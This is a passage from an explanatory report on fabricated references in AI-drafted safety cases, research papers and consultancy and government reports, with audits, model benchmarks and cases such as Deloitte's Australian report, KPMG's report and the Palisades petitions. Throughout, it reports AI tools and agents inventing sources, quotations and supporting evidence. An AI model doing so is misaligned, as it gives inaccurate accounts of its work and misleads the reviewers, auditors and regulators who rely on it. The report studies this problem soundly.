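The researchers also trained programs to tell human-written cases from generated ones. The two best were each right 97.2% of the time on a test set of 61 generated and 11 human cases, but a program that labelled everything as generated would have been right 84.7% of the time. The best programs made two mistakes each, and their F1 of 0.984 implies that at least one of the two was a human case labelled as generated.

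It's also unclear what these programs had learned to recognise. Ikhwantri and Marijan warn that the classifier may be detecting traces of the prompt that added the arrows. It may also be detecting differences in source or format, because 39 of the 46 human cases across the training and test data came from one drone project and used a different tree format, whereas all the generated cases used GSN. The researchers suggest using such a classifier to flag cases for closer inspection. Even a perfect one would reveal only who wrote the case, not whether the cited tests took place, since a model can cite an imaginary test and an engineer can cite one that was cancelled.

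### What citation coverage measures

The trial on the wildfire monitor introduced earlier was more realistic, because the agent could search a company's actual documents. Ikhwantri and colleagues gave the agent a product summary of less than 1,800 characters and one requirement at a time from the Cyber Resilience Act. The agent wrote a search query, read passages from the company's files and revised its query until it judged that it had enough information. It then produced a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. The researchers had instructed it to base the case on evidence and to state gaps openly. They ran the model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on their own equipment to keep confidential documents there.

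The 70 resulting cases covered seven requirements. Of their 356 evidence nodes, 307 (86.2%) contained a reference, a share the researchers call citation coverage. A node counts whether or not its source exists, so citation coverage is an upper limit on the share of nodes whose evidence exists. If the agent had invented 100 of the 307 references, citation coverage would be the same, but only 207 nodes (58.1%) would cite a source that exists.

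Because the agent had access to real files, it was less likely to invent many sources than in a test without documents. One of its tools could list the file names before it searched. But the agent filled in the source details itself, and the only automatic correction the paper describes fixes the output's format. On average, about seven references pointed to each of the 42 source entries, so one invented source name could affect seven evidence nodes, or 2% of the total.

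The 20 entries without a file extension might be real documents whose names the agent shortened, sections of real documents, or nonexistent sources. A script could have compared all 42 entries with the list of files the company had loaded, leaving a person to examine the few that didn't match. Ikhwantri and colleagues report no such check, and nobody outside the project can do one because the generated cases are confidential.

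They came closer to testing support when they trained a small language model, BERT, to judge whether one piece of text supports another. The training pairs came from 40 of the generated cases. Each genuine pair combined an evidence description with the claim above it, while each false pair combined the evidence with an unrelated claim. They then tested the model on an independent auditor's records for three other requirements. It judged 88% of the pairs correctly, but there were only 24 pairs, so the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from roughly 69% to 96%.

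The test also compares the claim with a description of the evidence, without opening the evidence. If an agent writes "TR-219 shows that the brakes released correctly at −20 °C" beneath the claim "The brakes work correctly below freezing," the program should approve it because the description supports the claim, even though TR-219 doesn't exist. Invented evidence may even pass more easily than real evidence, because the model can write a description that fits the claim exactly. For a real report, such as the dry-track TR-207, the program could catch the mismatch only if the agent's description mentioned that the track was dry.

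The researchers acknowledge this limit, saying that they verify the consistency of the generated text rather than the correctness of the evidence. The consistency judgements may also be unreliable. The monitor's product owner, who was also one of the researchers, reviewed examples of BERT's judgements and the words that had influenced them. For the version that scored 88%, the product owner considered the judgement technically correct in only 41.7% of the examples. The remaining 58.3% were not all definite disagreements, because "unsure" was one of the possible answers.

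### Safety cases in real use

Nobody appears to have published a count of fabricated evidence in safety cases that companies have used to approve a product. Counting it would require access to both the safety case and the company's internal records, and companies keep most of this material confidential. Even human-written cases are rarely public. The trials above used GPT-4o or a fairly small open model, so their results are weak evidence about current agents that can search a whole document archive and check their own references.

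The nearest evidence from practice comes from medicines regulation. When inspectors from Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, find problems at a company, the company must explain in writing how it will correct them. Inspectors have to check the claims and references in these responses, as assessors do with safety cases. MHRA's *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses* (2026) describes AI-generated responses citing MHRA guidance that doesn't exist. One response concerned a serious deficiency that affected patient safety. Checking it required several specialist teams and a full analysis of the regulator's earlier guidance, and took more than 20 hours instead of about four.

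Part of that extra time probably went on the response's other inaccuracies, so the figures don't show how much time a false reference adds. The MHRA also doesn't say how many responses there were in total or how many contained invented guidance. It has invited companies to disclose their use of AI voluntarily, but companies that check their references carefully may be more willing to do so. Counting errors only in the disclosed responses could therefore make AI-written documents look more reliable than they are.

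## What audits of citations in research papers find

References to published studies are easier to check than references to internal records such as TR-207, which nobody outside the company can look up. Public indexes such as OpenAlex and Google Scholar list hundreds of millions of papers, and most reference lists follow a few standard formats, so a program can run an existence check on millions of references. Research papers therefore provide the best measurements of how many fabricated references reach finished documents. Engineers cite published studies too (a braking safety case might cite one on drivers' reaction times), but most of their references point to internal records that no public index contains.

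### The audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from four collections. Three hold preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and the researchers took a random 10% of these.

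They set aside the 18.2% of references that had no title and checked the rest in three steps:

1. They searched for each title in a combined copy of two indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in wording. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove news articles, government reports and other non-academic sources, and to correct titles that the software had misread. After a second search, 1.54% of references remained unmatched.
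3. They looked for those in Google Scholar. If a work appeared there only because other papers cited it, they generally required at least three such mentions before accepting it as real. A fabricated reference can enter the index through the very paper that contains it, so one mention proves little.

Some of the references left over were real. They cited obscure or foreign-language works that the indexes miss, and papers from before ChatGPT had such references too. The researchers therefore treated the earlier failure rate as a baseline and measured only the excess above it:

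U = α + ε(t) + γ(j) + error

U is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 otherwise. γ(j) adjusts for the journal or other venue, since some venues are harder to find than others. ε(t) is the excess share of unmatched references in month t compared with November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In an invented example, if 0.30% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 0.69% of similar references were unmatched in August 2025, the excess would be 0.39 percentage points. Multiplying the excess by the number of references that month gives the estimated number of "hallucinated citations".

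This method estimates a total without identifying which references are fabricated. The estimate is reliable only if nothing else has changed. For example, if authors had begun citing more works that the indexes miss, the method would count those works as hallucinated. As a test, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe the results as broadly consistent with the estimates in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. The estimate could also be too low, because a check of titles alone misses references that combine a real title with invented authors.

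### What 146,932 hallucinated citations means

The researchers' estimate for 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated citations across the four collections. They had data up to August and projected the remaining months by assuming exponential growth. Dividing that total by 111 million would give about 0.13%, but this is misleading because the 111 million references cover almost six years and only a tenth of PubMed Central. The August figures allow a better calculation, since dividing each count by its rate gives the number of references behind it:

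| Collection | Excess rate, August 2025 | Hallucinated citations that month | Implied references, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 0.86 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 0.23 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 0.04 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 3.01 |
| All four | 0.31% | 12,738 | 4.14 |

About one reference in 325 was hallucinated in August. The monthly average for the year was 12,244 hallucinated references, close to the August count, so the rate for the whole year was also about 0.3%. Papers had an average of 44 references, so there was roughly one hallucinated citation for every seven papers. Fewer than one in seven papers must have been affected, because some contain several.

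The SSRN count looks low because it implies 40,000 references in August, whereas the researchers collected an average of about 390,000 a month from SSRN. Missing titles or late records may explain the gap. If SSRN had supplied a normal month's references at the same 1.91% rate, the overall rate would be about 0.4%.

The increase was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search tools and research assistants that add citations automatically. Rates were highest in the social sciences and computing, and in papers by single authors or small teams. Last-named authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. ArXiv subfields with more signs of AI writing also tended to have more hallucinated citations (a correlation of 0.44). This correlation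 supports AI as a major cause, but it can't show where any particular reference came from.

The bad references were spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points, so a few reckless authors can't account for most of the increase.

Existing checks caught few hallucinated citations. Moderators at arXiv screen submissions for suitability and don't systematically check references. The papers they rejected had a hallucination rate of 2.2% by August 2025, several times that of accepted papers, but an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent citations still passed moderation. The researchers also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained in the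 published version.

### A second biomedical audit with a much lower count

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter published in *The Lancet* the same month, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

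The difference is probably mainly due to which references each group could test. Topaz and colleagues kept only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that leads to one indexed paper. They compared the paper under that number with the paper the reference described, then searched four databases for any title that didn't match. An invented paper has no identifier, so this method can find it only if the reference carries another paper's number. The 23% of references they excluded included websites, books and invented references with no number.

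They also filtered out doubtful cases. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the system's classifications in a test of 500 entries, but the test didn't measure how many fabricated references the system missed. The count of 4,046 is therefore best read as a minimum.

The method stayed the same throughout, so the trend is more informative than the total. About one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 among papers published in 2026 up to mid-February. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. But of the 30 references checked in a paper on a urinary surgery technique, 60% were invented, and the invented ones named real urologists and fitted the paper's narrow topic. The researchers also found patterns typical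 of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, so AI writing tools may not explain the whole increase. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers were still uncorrected.

### Conference papers checked by hand

In several smaller audits, software flagged suspicious references and people decided which were false. This takes far more work per reference, but it identifies specific cases that others can check.

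In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. They selected references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv and searched several databases for titles at least 90% similar. This search flagged 2,950 papers with at least one suspicious reference, which they then checked by hand. They counted a reference as hallucinated if they could find no such work, or if the closest match differed in at least two important details, such as title and authors. They stopped checking each paper at the first hallucinated reference, so their results count papers, not references.

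They confirmed 295 affected papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025, and therefore cleared nine in ten of the papers the software had flagged. Only 5% of papers with a single suspicious reference were confirmed, but 59 of the 77 papers with four or more (77%) had at least one hallucinated reference. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, report that checks of the final versions for ACL 2026 found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

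*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027; online September 2026), a study of computing education, used a stricter test. The researchers counted a reference only if it contained provably false information, such as page numbers at which no paper begins. They examined 113,588 references from 2021 onwards and picked out 464 candidates, some with authors that didn't match the title and others with a title they couldn't find. They searched for each candidate by hand, and a second reviewer checked those they couldn't trace.

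Thirty references in 14 papers met this standard, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the count rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Thirteen of the references appeared to be entirely invented. The other 17 attached false details to a real title, so they would probably have passed Zhao and colleagues' title check. Denny and colleagues also found that many apparent errors were in the digital library's records. Of 828 references they examined because the listed authors seemed wrong, 229 were correct in the paper itself.

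Audits that include years before ChatGPT offer the best comparison with human writing. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked every paper from four high-performance computing conferences in 2021 and 2025. Their software required an exact title match and left about 5 to 10 references per paper for people to check. Excluding minor errors, they found no untraceable titles in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers.

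Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *GhostCite* that people made such errors too. They checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. Their software flagged 2,530 references, and manual review found that 739 of these were invalid, either because they were untraceable or because their details were seriously wrong. From 2020 to 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had at least one invalid reference, and the rate was about the same before ChatGPT. It rose to 1.61% in 2025. One mistaken title for a real paper, AugMix, appeared in 16 papers, and the researchers traced it to the "cite" button on a conference website. Authors can therefore spread a false reference that no language model invented by copying it from a source they trust.

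| Audit | Papers | Affected earlier | Affected most recently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical journals | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security conferences | 0.89% (2020–2024 average) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology conferences | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Bienz and colleagues | High-performance computing conferences | None (2021) | 3.7% (2025) |
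| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE Technical Symposium | 3 papers (2025) | 7 papers (2026) |

The audits differ too much in what they counted to rank the fields, but all five found an increase.

### Why models asked for references do so much worse

Xu and colleagues also tested 13 models directly, and the share of invalid references ranged from 14% to 95%. They gave the models one representative paper for each of 40 areas of computing and asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in that area. The prompt told the model to output only the references, with no explanations or apologies, and never to return an empty list. Like the forms discussed earlier, it left no way to give fewer references than requested and explain why.

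The researchers ran the requests with web search and step-by-step reasoning switched off, then with both switched on:

| Model | Invalid, all requests | Search and reasoning off | Search and reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3% | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 41.9% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
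| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 71.9% | 75.8% | 68.1% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 78.6% | 75.8% | 94.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.9% | 95.3% | 94.6% |

The table is poor evidence about models that can look references up. The researchers reached the models through another company's service, and they warn that its settings may not have activated the developers' full search tools. Real access to search would probably make a larger difference than the table shows. On average, 60% of references were invalid in software engineering, compared with 29% in language technology. References dated 2000 failed 28% of the time and those dated 2025 failed 99% of the time, as one would expect from models working from memory, since their training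 data contained few or no papers from 2025.

All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. Other tests also found high rates. Naser checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models, and even the best had a rate of 11.4%. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* covers slightly newer systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, but only 36 documents. In that study, models gave more invalid references when prompts demanded citations more strictly, and more unsupported claims with no citation when prompts were freer. No comparable test of the leading models of late 2026 appears to be public.

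Even for one model, results depend heavily on how it is asked for references. Bienz and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT 5 invent a complete citation and never succeeded, although it often got authors and identifiers wrong. They don't say how many times they tried. ChatGPT may have been able to search the web in their test, and they had not forbidden it to return a short list. In Xu and colleagues' test, about half of GPT-5's references were invalid.

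Even a benchmark with perfectly realistic prompts would give a higher rate than an audit of published papers, because the two use different denominators. The benchmark counts only references that a model suggested, while the audit counts every reference in a paper, including those the author has known for years. A simple model of the relationship is

published rate = s × h × k

where s is the share of references that begin as a model's suggestion, h is the share of those suggestions that are invented, and k is the share of invented suggestions that survive checking by authors, reviewers and editors. With h at 50%, a published rate of 0.3% requires s × k to be 0.6%. That would happen if, for example, 5% of references began as suggestions and 12% of the invented ones survived. Nobody has measured s or k well enough to say whether these values are right. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 13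 of 75 researchers who used AI admitted citing papers it suggested without reading them, so k is unlikely to be zero.

The two figures are not interchangeable. Someone about to paste in a model's suggested references needs h for that model and prompt, while a reader choosing a reference at random from a published paper needs the published rate.

### What carries over to engineering documents

The 0.3% rate might very roughly apply to citations of published studies in an engineering report, if its authors used AI much as researchers did in 2025. It doesn't apply to references to test reports, hazard logs or design decisions. These rarely appear in training data, but an agent may be able to look them up in the company's archive.

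Zhao and colleagues argue that fabricated content is probably more common where science's indexes and layers of review are missing, such as in legal filings and company knowledge bases. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. An engineering firm that keeps a complete register of its test reports can establish that TR-219 isn't one of them, and an outside auditor can do the same if given access to the register. Researchers can't be as certain that a paper doesn't exist, because no public index lists every paper.

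Bad references are thinly spread, so an auditor who checks only a sample can easily miss them. If one of a document's 44 references is fabricated, an auditor who checks five at random has an 89% chance of missing it. The pattern may differ in safety cases, but auditors have no reason to assume that fabricated references will be grouped conspicuously. The hybrids that Denny and colleagues found are a further reason to check report titles as well as numbers.

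A cited document can also appear after someone has cited it. One otherwise untraceable title in Bienz and colleagues' study turned up on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers, as an unfinished document with empty figures. Somebody had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline. An auditor could check a company's archive for the same warning sign by comparing the date of a test report with the date of the safety case that first cited it.

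References that exist but don't support the claims citing them may be more common than fabricated ones. According to a summary by the software company IntuitionLabs, an audit of AI research agents found that over 94% of their links worked, but only 39% to 77% of their statements about the sources were accurate. Those figures are for web research and can't be applied to safety cases, though safety cases could have the same problem.

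A company could adapt Zhao and colleagues' method to its own files by counting the references that it can't find in its document register. It would use the same criteria for documents from before and after its engineers began using AI. The earlier documents would provide the human baseline that public studies of engineering records lack.

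## Case reports of official and safety documents with false references

Case reports sometimes show how a false reference got into a particular document or what its readers did about it, especially when a government or a court releases the correspondence. Audits rarely show this, though they can measure how common false references are across thousands of papers. The fullest record concerns a report written solely to provide assurance.

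### Deloitte's assurance report for the Australian government

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a set of rules and software for penalising jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. In December 2024 the government department that runs it hired the consultancy Deloitte to check whether the system was working as intended. Deloitte compared the software with the law and the department's policies, then delivered a statement of assurance in June 2025 and a final report in July, which was 237 pages long (Fortune, 2025). Assessing a safety case is similar, since people who haven't examined the system will rely on the assessor's judgement. Deloitte's findings included poor traceability between the system's rules and the legislation, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*.

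On 22 August 2025 a journalist asked the department about errors that a welfare academic, Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney, had noticed in the report. The questions are in a set of papers that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released under freedom of information law. They concerned four works:

- Two were books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them cited on five pages of the report. Crawford confirmed that neither existed.
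- One was a journal article by Carolyn Adams, complete with volume, issue and page numbers, which also appeared not to exist.
- One was a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. Deloitte had cited it in support of design principles for the software, but according to the enquiry Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare.

The report also contained an invented quotation from a judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a Federal Court case. The case is real and has a court file number, although Storyboard18 describes it as fabricated. Anyone who checked only that the case existed would have missed the false quotation.

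Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance has also released. The employment department had approved one AI tool, for analysing the software's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI system running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, for two tasks that Deloitte described as "publishing related". The team had the tools shorten an existing summary of the Amato case, and complete and format the citations using its full list of sources, the draft citations and a style guide. Deloitte's staff had been trained to check AI output against the sources, and their review caught some errors but not all.

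If this account is right, supplying the genuine sources didn't prevent the fabrication. A request to "complete" a citation also resembles the forms discussed earlier, because it requires a publisher and page numbers whether or not the draft has them. Crawford had written blog posts with titles similar to those of the two nonexistent books, so the tools may have turned references to the posts into references to books, but only someone with Deloitte's original source list could confirm this. In the braking project, the equivalent would be a request to tidy the reference list of a finished safety case, which an engineer might think too minor a change to need another technical review.

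Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed the employment department of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, denied this in a letter dated 8 September. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to AI. She asked Deloitte to correct its statement and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the A$440,000 price. By then Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. It later had to make a partial refund.

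The department published a corrected report on 3 October, with more than a dozen errors removed, according to Region, a Canberra news site. Fortune reports that the nonexistent works Deloitte removed included some attributed to software engineering experts. Deloitte also added a disclosure about AI. In its covering letter, it described the disclosure as a record of the approved tool for the technical work. It didn't mention the tools that had formatted the citations.

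Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings, and Accounting Times quotes a departmental spokesperson as saying that the recommendations were unchanged. Rishniw had written that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations". The findings about the software probably didn't depend on the invented books, because Deloitte could examine the code directly. But Deloitte's statement of assurance, the *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, named a review of academic literature as one of its methods, so some of the legal and policy argument may have depended on the invented books. With a GSN diagram, a reader could start from a withdrawn source and find every claim that relied on it. Deloitte's letter about the corrections contains no such analysis, so outsiders have only the firm's word that nothing else needed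 to change.

### Other consultants' and government reports

In October 2025 the accounting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on how companies around the world use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, checked the report's 45 citations in June 2026. *Chasing the Hallucinations* reports that five are accurate and 12 are too vague to trace. The other 28 seem to refer to real pages but have a wrong title, and often a wrong author or date as well. GPTZero classed 16 of these as hallucinations and was unsure about the other 12. Few of the 28 would count as fabricated in the strict sense, since the pages they refer to probably exist.

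GPTZero also judged whether the 33 traceable sources supported KPMG's claims. Its two sets of verdicts combine as follows:

| Verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Supports it in part | Does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| All traceable | 12 | 7 | 14 | 33 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with six of the 16 "hallucinations". The numbers are small and rely on one company's judgement, and one of the two accurate citations that failed may have done so only because its footnote was placed two paragraphs too late. Still, in this report the accuracy of a citation did not indicate whether the source supported the claim. For example, KPMG cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway uses AI agents, but the release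 didn't mention AI. In another source, about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" were people.

Anyone can confirm the wrong titles and missing support, but the use of AI is an inference. GPTZero points out that the same odd mistakes recur throughout the list, such as naming the company an article is about as its author. But its definition of a "vibe citation" already includes the inference, because it covers only errors that look typical of AI and unlikely from a person. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the system KPMG used and how much AI was involved remain unconfirmed. KPMG removed the report and began a review. It told City AM (*KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*) that it expected staff to follow its AI guidelines, but did not say whether anyone had used AI on this report.

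GPTZero alleged in August 2026 that at least four reports by PwC Middle East contained invented citations and claims. PwC, another of the four largest accounting firms, replied that it has quality control processes and expects staff to follow them, according to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*. The firm neither admitted nor denied using AI. GPTZero also found that 16 of the 27 citations in a 2025 EY Canada report were to nonexistent sources, according to Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*. EY withdrew the report.

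The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that two of its 2025 reports on cyber threats contained sources invented by AI, according to Scroll.in. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, had found some passages unconvincing and clicked on the links, many of which didn't work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes (5.3%) were wrong, according to Heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. Manufacturers might reasonably cite reports like these when they assess the risks to a product, and the false source would then be in the cited report rather than in the document under audit.

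In the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, journalists found false citations in a 526-page healthcare report by Deloitte, and the firm corrected and reissued it. The province has since changed its standard terms for bidders, who must now disclose every intended use of AI. The government may assess the risks before or after it awards a contract. Under similar terms in Australia, Deloitte would have had to disclose a plan to format citations with ChatGPT.

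The US government's 2025 *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health also contained false references. *The Washington Post* found a marker associated with ChatGPT in some of the web addresses, according to iAfrica. The marker is good evidence that those links came from ChatGPT, but it doesn't show who or what wrote the rest. The White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues", and a revised version appeared within hours.

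### A dispute over fire protection at a nuclear plant

The closest well-documented case to safety engineering comes from American nuclear licensing. Holtec, which owns the Palisades plant in Michigan, asked for an extra operating cycle to finish the changes that a fire protection standard required. Alan Blind, who isn't a lawyer, petitioned against the request, at first alone and later with 12 other people. The petitions came before a licensing board of three administrative judges. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2025), the judges reprimanded Blind for errors that included almost every kind of bad reference:

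- **Invented quotations.** Blind repeatedly quoted a requirement for vents to remove "noncondensable" gases from the reactor, and attributed it to guidance that the commission wrote after the Three Mile Island accident. The quotation isn't in that guidance, which spells the word "noncondensible".
- **Nonexistent documents.** Blind gave the same number in the commission's archive for two different fire protection documents. The archive has nothing under that number.
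- **Real numbers for the wrong documents.** The archive number for an earlier piece of guidance led to an unrelated report from 2012. Even the right number would have led to guidance that the commission had already replaced.
- **Altered quotations.** Five passages from another Palisades filing were largely genuine, but all had the wrong page number. Two of them named the wrong regulation, and one left out words that limited its meaning.

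The judges first looked for each quotation at the place cited. When they couldn't find it, they often searched the whole document, then searched for short phrases from the quotation. A single copying error can make a search for a full sentence fail. For the vent requirement, neither "pressurizer steam" nor "flow capacity" appeared anywhere in the guidance. The judges say the work took "myriad hours" but give no figure. They assume that lawyers for Holtec and for the commission's staff had to do the same work, and they warn that they won't be as patient again.

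The order records no admission that Blind used AI. The judges inferred AI use mainly from a sentence left in the text that began "Let me know if you'd like this section formatted for insertion". They also noted that the first petition was 185 pages long and came only 12 days after the public notice. They decided that the cause didn't matter, because anyone who signs a filing is responsible for its references. They had warned the parties of this in their first order, in a section about AI. They chose a mild sanction, partly because it appeared to be Blind's first offence and the petitioners had already withdrawn.

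These references were in a challenge to the plant's safety, not in the operator's own safety documents. The commission's staff approved Holtec's request on 20 November 2025, the petitioners withdrew the same day, and the judges never ruled on their concerns. A fabricated reference can discredit a valid warning as well as lend false support to a safety claim, which is the more common fear. If a critic reports a real hazard but supports it with an invented quotation, the people who could act on it have a reason to stop reading.

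### Safety cases and regulators' own tools

There appear to be no confirmed public examples of fabricated references in building and structural reports, environmental impact statements, or manufacturers' and operators' own safety cases. The closest examples are the Palisades petitions and the false guidance, described earlier, that Britain's medicines regulator found in companies' responses to inspectors.

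In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced an AI system called Elsa to help staff with work that includes reviewing drugs. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports that three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* reports that the agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, conceded that Elsa is no different in this respect from many other language models. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA flatly denied that Elsa can hallucinate. The employees are unnamed, and their complaint is about Elsa's answers, which staff may have corrected before using them.

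More safety documents will soon start as AI drafts. In a demonstration that the US Department of Energy announced in 2026, a tool from Everstar wrote a 208-page chapter of a nuclear licence application in about a day, which would normally take a team four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). An expert who reviewed the chapter compared it to a "Revision 0 document", or first draft, but this describes its general quality and doesn't measure how many of its references were wrong. OpenAI and a government laboratory are also testing coding agents on environmental impact statements, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026).

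### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can fail badly even when AI is not involved. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the loss, explained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe and ignited.

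The Nimrod already had a safety case. The manufacturer BAE Systems had written it with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* reproduces Haddon-Cave's verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* gives the review's detailed criticisms of BAE, including that it had left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot-air ducts that included this pipe, was in both groups.

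The faults that the review describes are mainly unfinished and mistaken analysis. BAE had identified and numbered H73, so a reference to it would have passed a check that the entry existed. Anyone who opened the entry could have seen that its assessment was unfinished. But at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the Ministry of Defence team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the work was complete and ready to sign off. The wing commander who signed it off had "failed to check carefully", in words quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

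The same essay compares the Nimrod safety case with the food safety plan of a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak. The butcher had claimed to cool meat faster than is physically possible, and the inspectors hadn't noticed. These examples suggest that an auditor can't assume the people who signed a document read it closely, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

AI could still have made the Nimrod safety case harder to check. The word "Open" beside H73 was a warning, and a language model asked to complete the hazard log might have replaced it, just as it might fill in the undeveloped cold-weather goal in the braking example.

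### Why known cases can't give a rate

The Nimrod safety case came under public scrutiny only because an aircraft was lost. Most of the AI cases came to light because the documents were already public, and an academic, journalists, university researchers and a software company found errors in them. Deloitte's client had received the report weeks earlier but learned of the invented books from a journalist. Outsiders can't check a confidential safety case this way. If its assessor finds a fabricated reference, the company will probably correct it without anyone else hearing of it.

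Suppose that 2% of 1,000 public reports contain a fabricated reference, and that outsiders check half of the reports. They will find about ten reports with fabricated references. Suppose also that 4% of 1,000 confidential safety cases contain one, but outsiders see only one safety case in a hundred. The expected number found is then 0.4, so the safety cases would look far better than the public reports even though they are twice as likely to contain a fabricated reference.

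The choice of documents also makes these error rates unrepresentative. GPTZero found the KPMG report through an automated search for reports with hallucinated citations, and it has a commercial reason to publicise errors by famous firms. Its finding that 40 of KPMG's 45 citation titles were wrong therefore can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary consultants' reports. ENISA's 5.3% can't either, because the researchers checked that report after it had made them suspicious. The audits of research papers found much lower rates, about 0.3% of references in the largest, partly because they included papers that nobody had reason to doubt.

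*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) records 100 British court cases, some confirmed and some only suspected. Growth in such a list could mean that lawyers and litigants are submitting more false citations or that judges have started looking for them.

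## How false references affect the agents, reviewers and auditors who rely on them

A false reference does little harm until somebody relies on it. The effect of relying on one is easiest to measure in coding agents, because researchers can give an agent the same task many times, change one line of a document and record every command the agent then runs. There are fewer experiments on people, and none involved safety cases. The effect on auditors is best estimated by calculation.

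### Agents that follow an outdated rule

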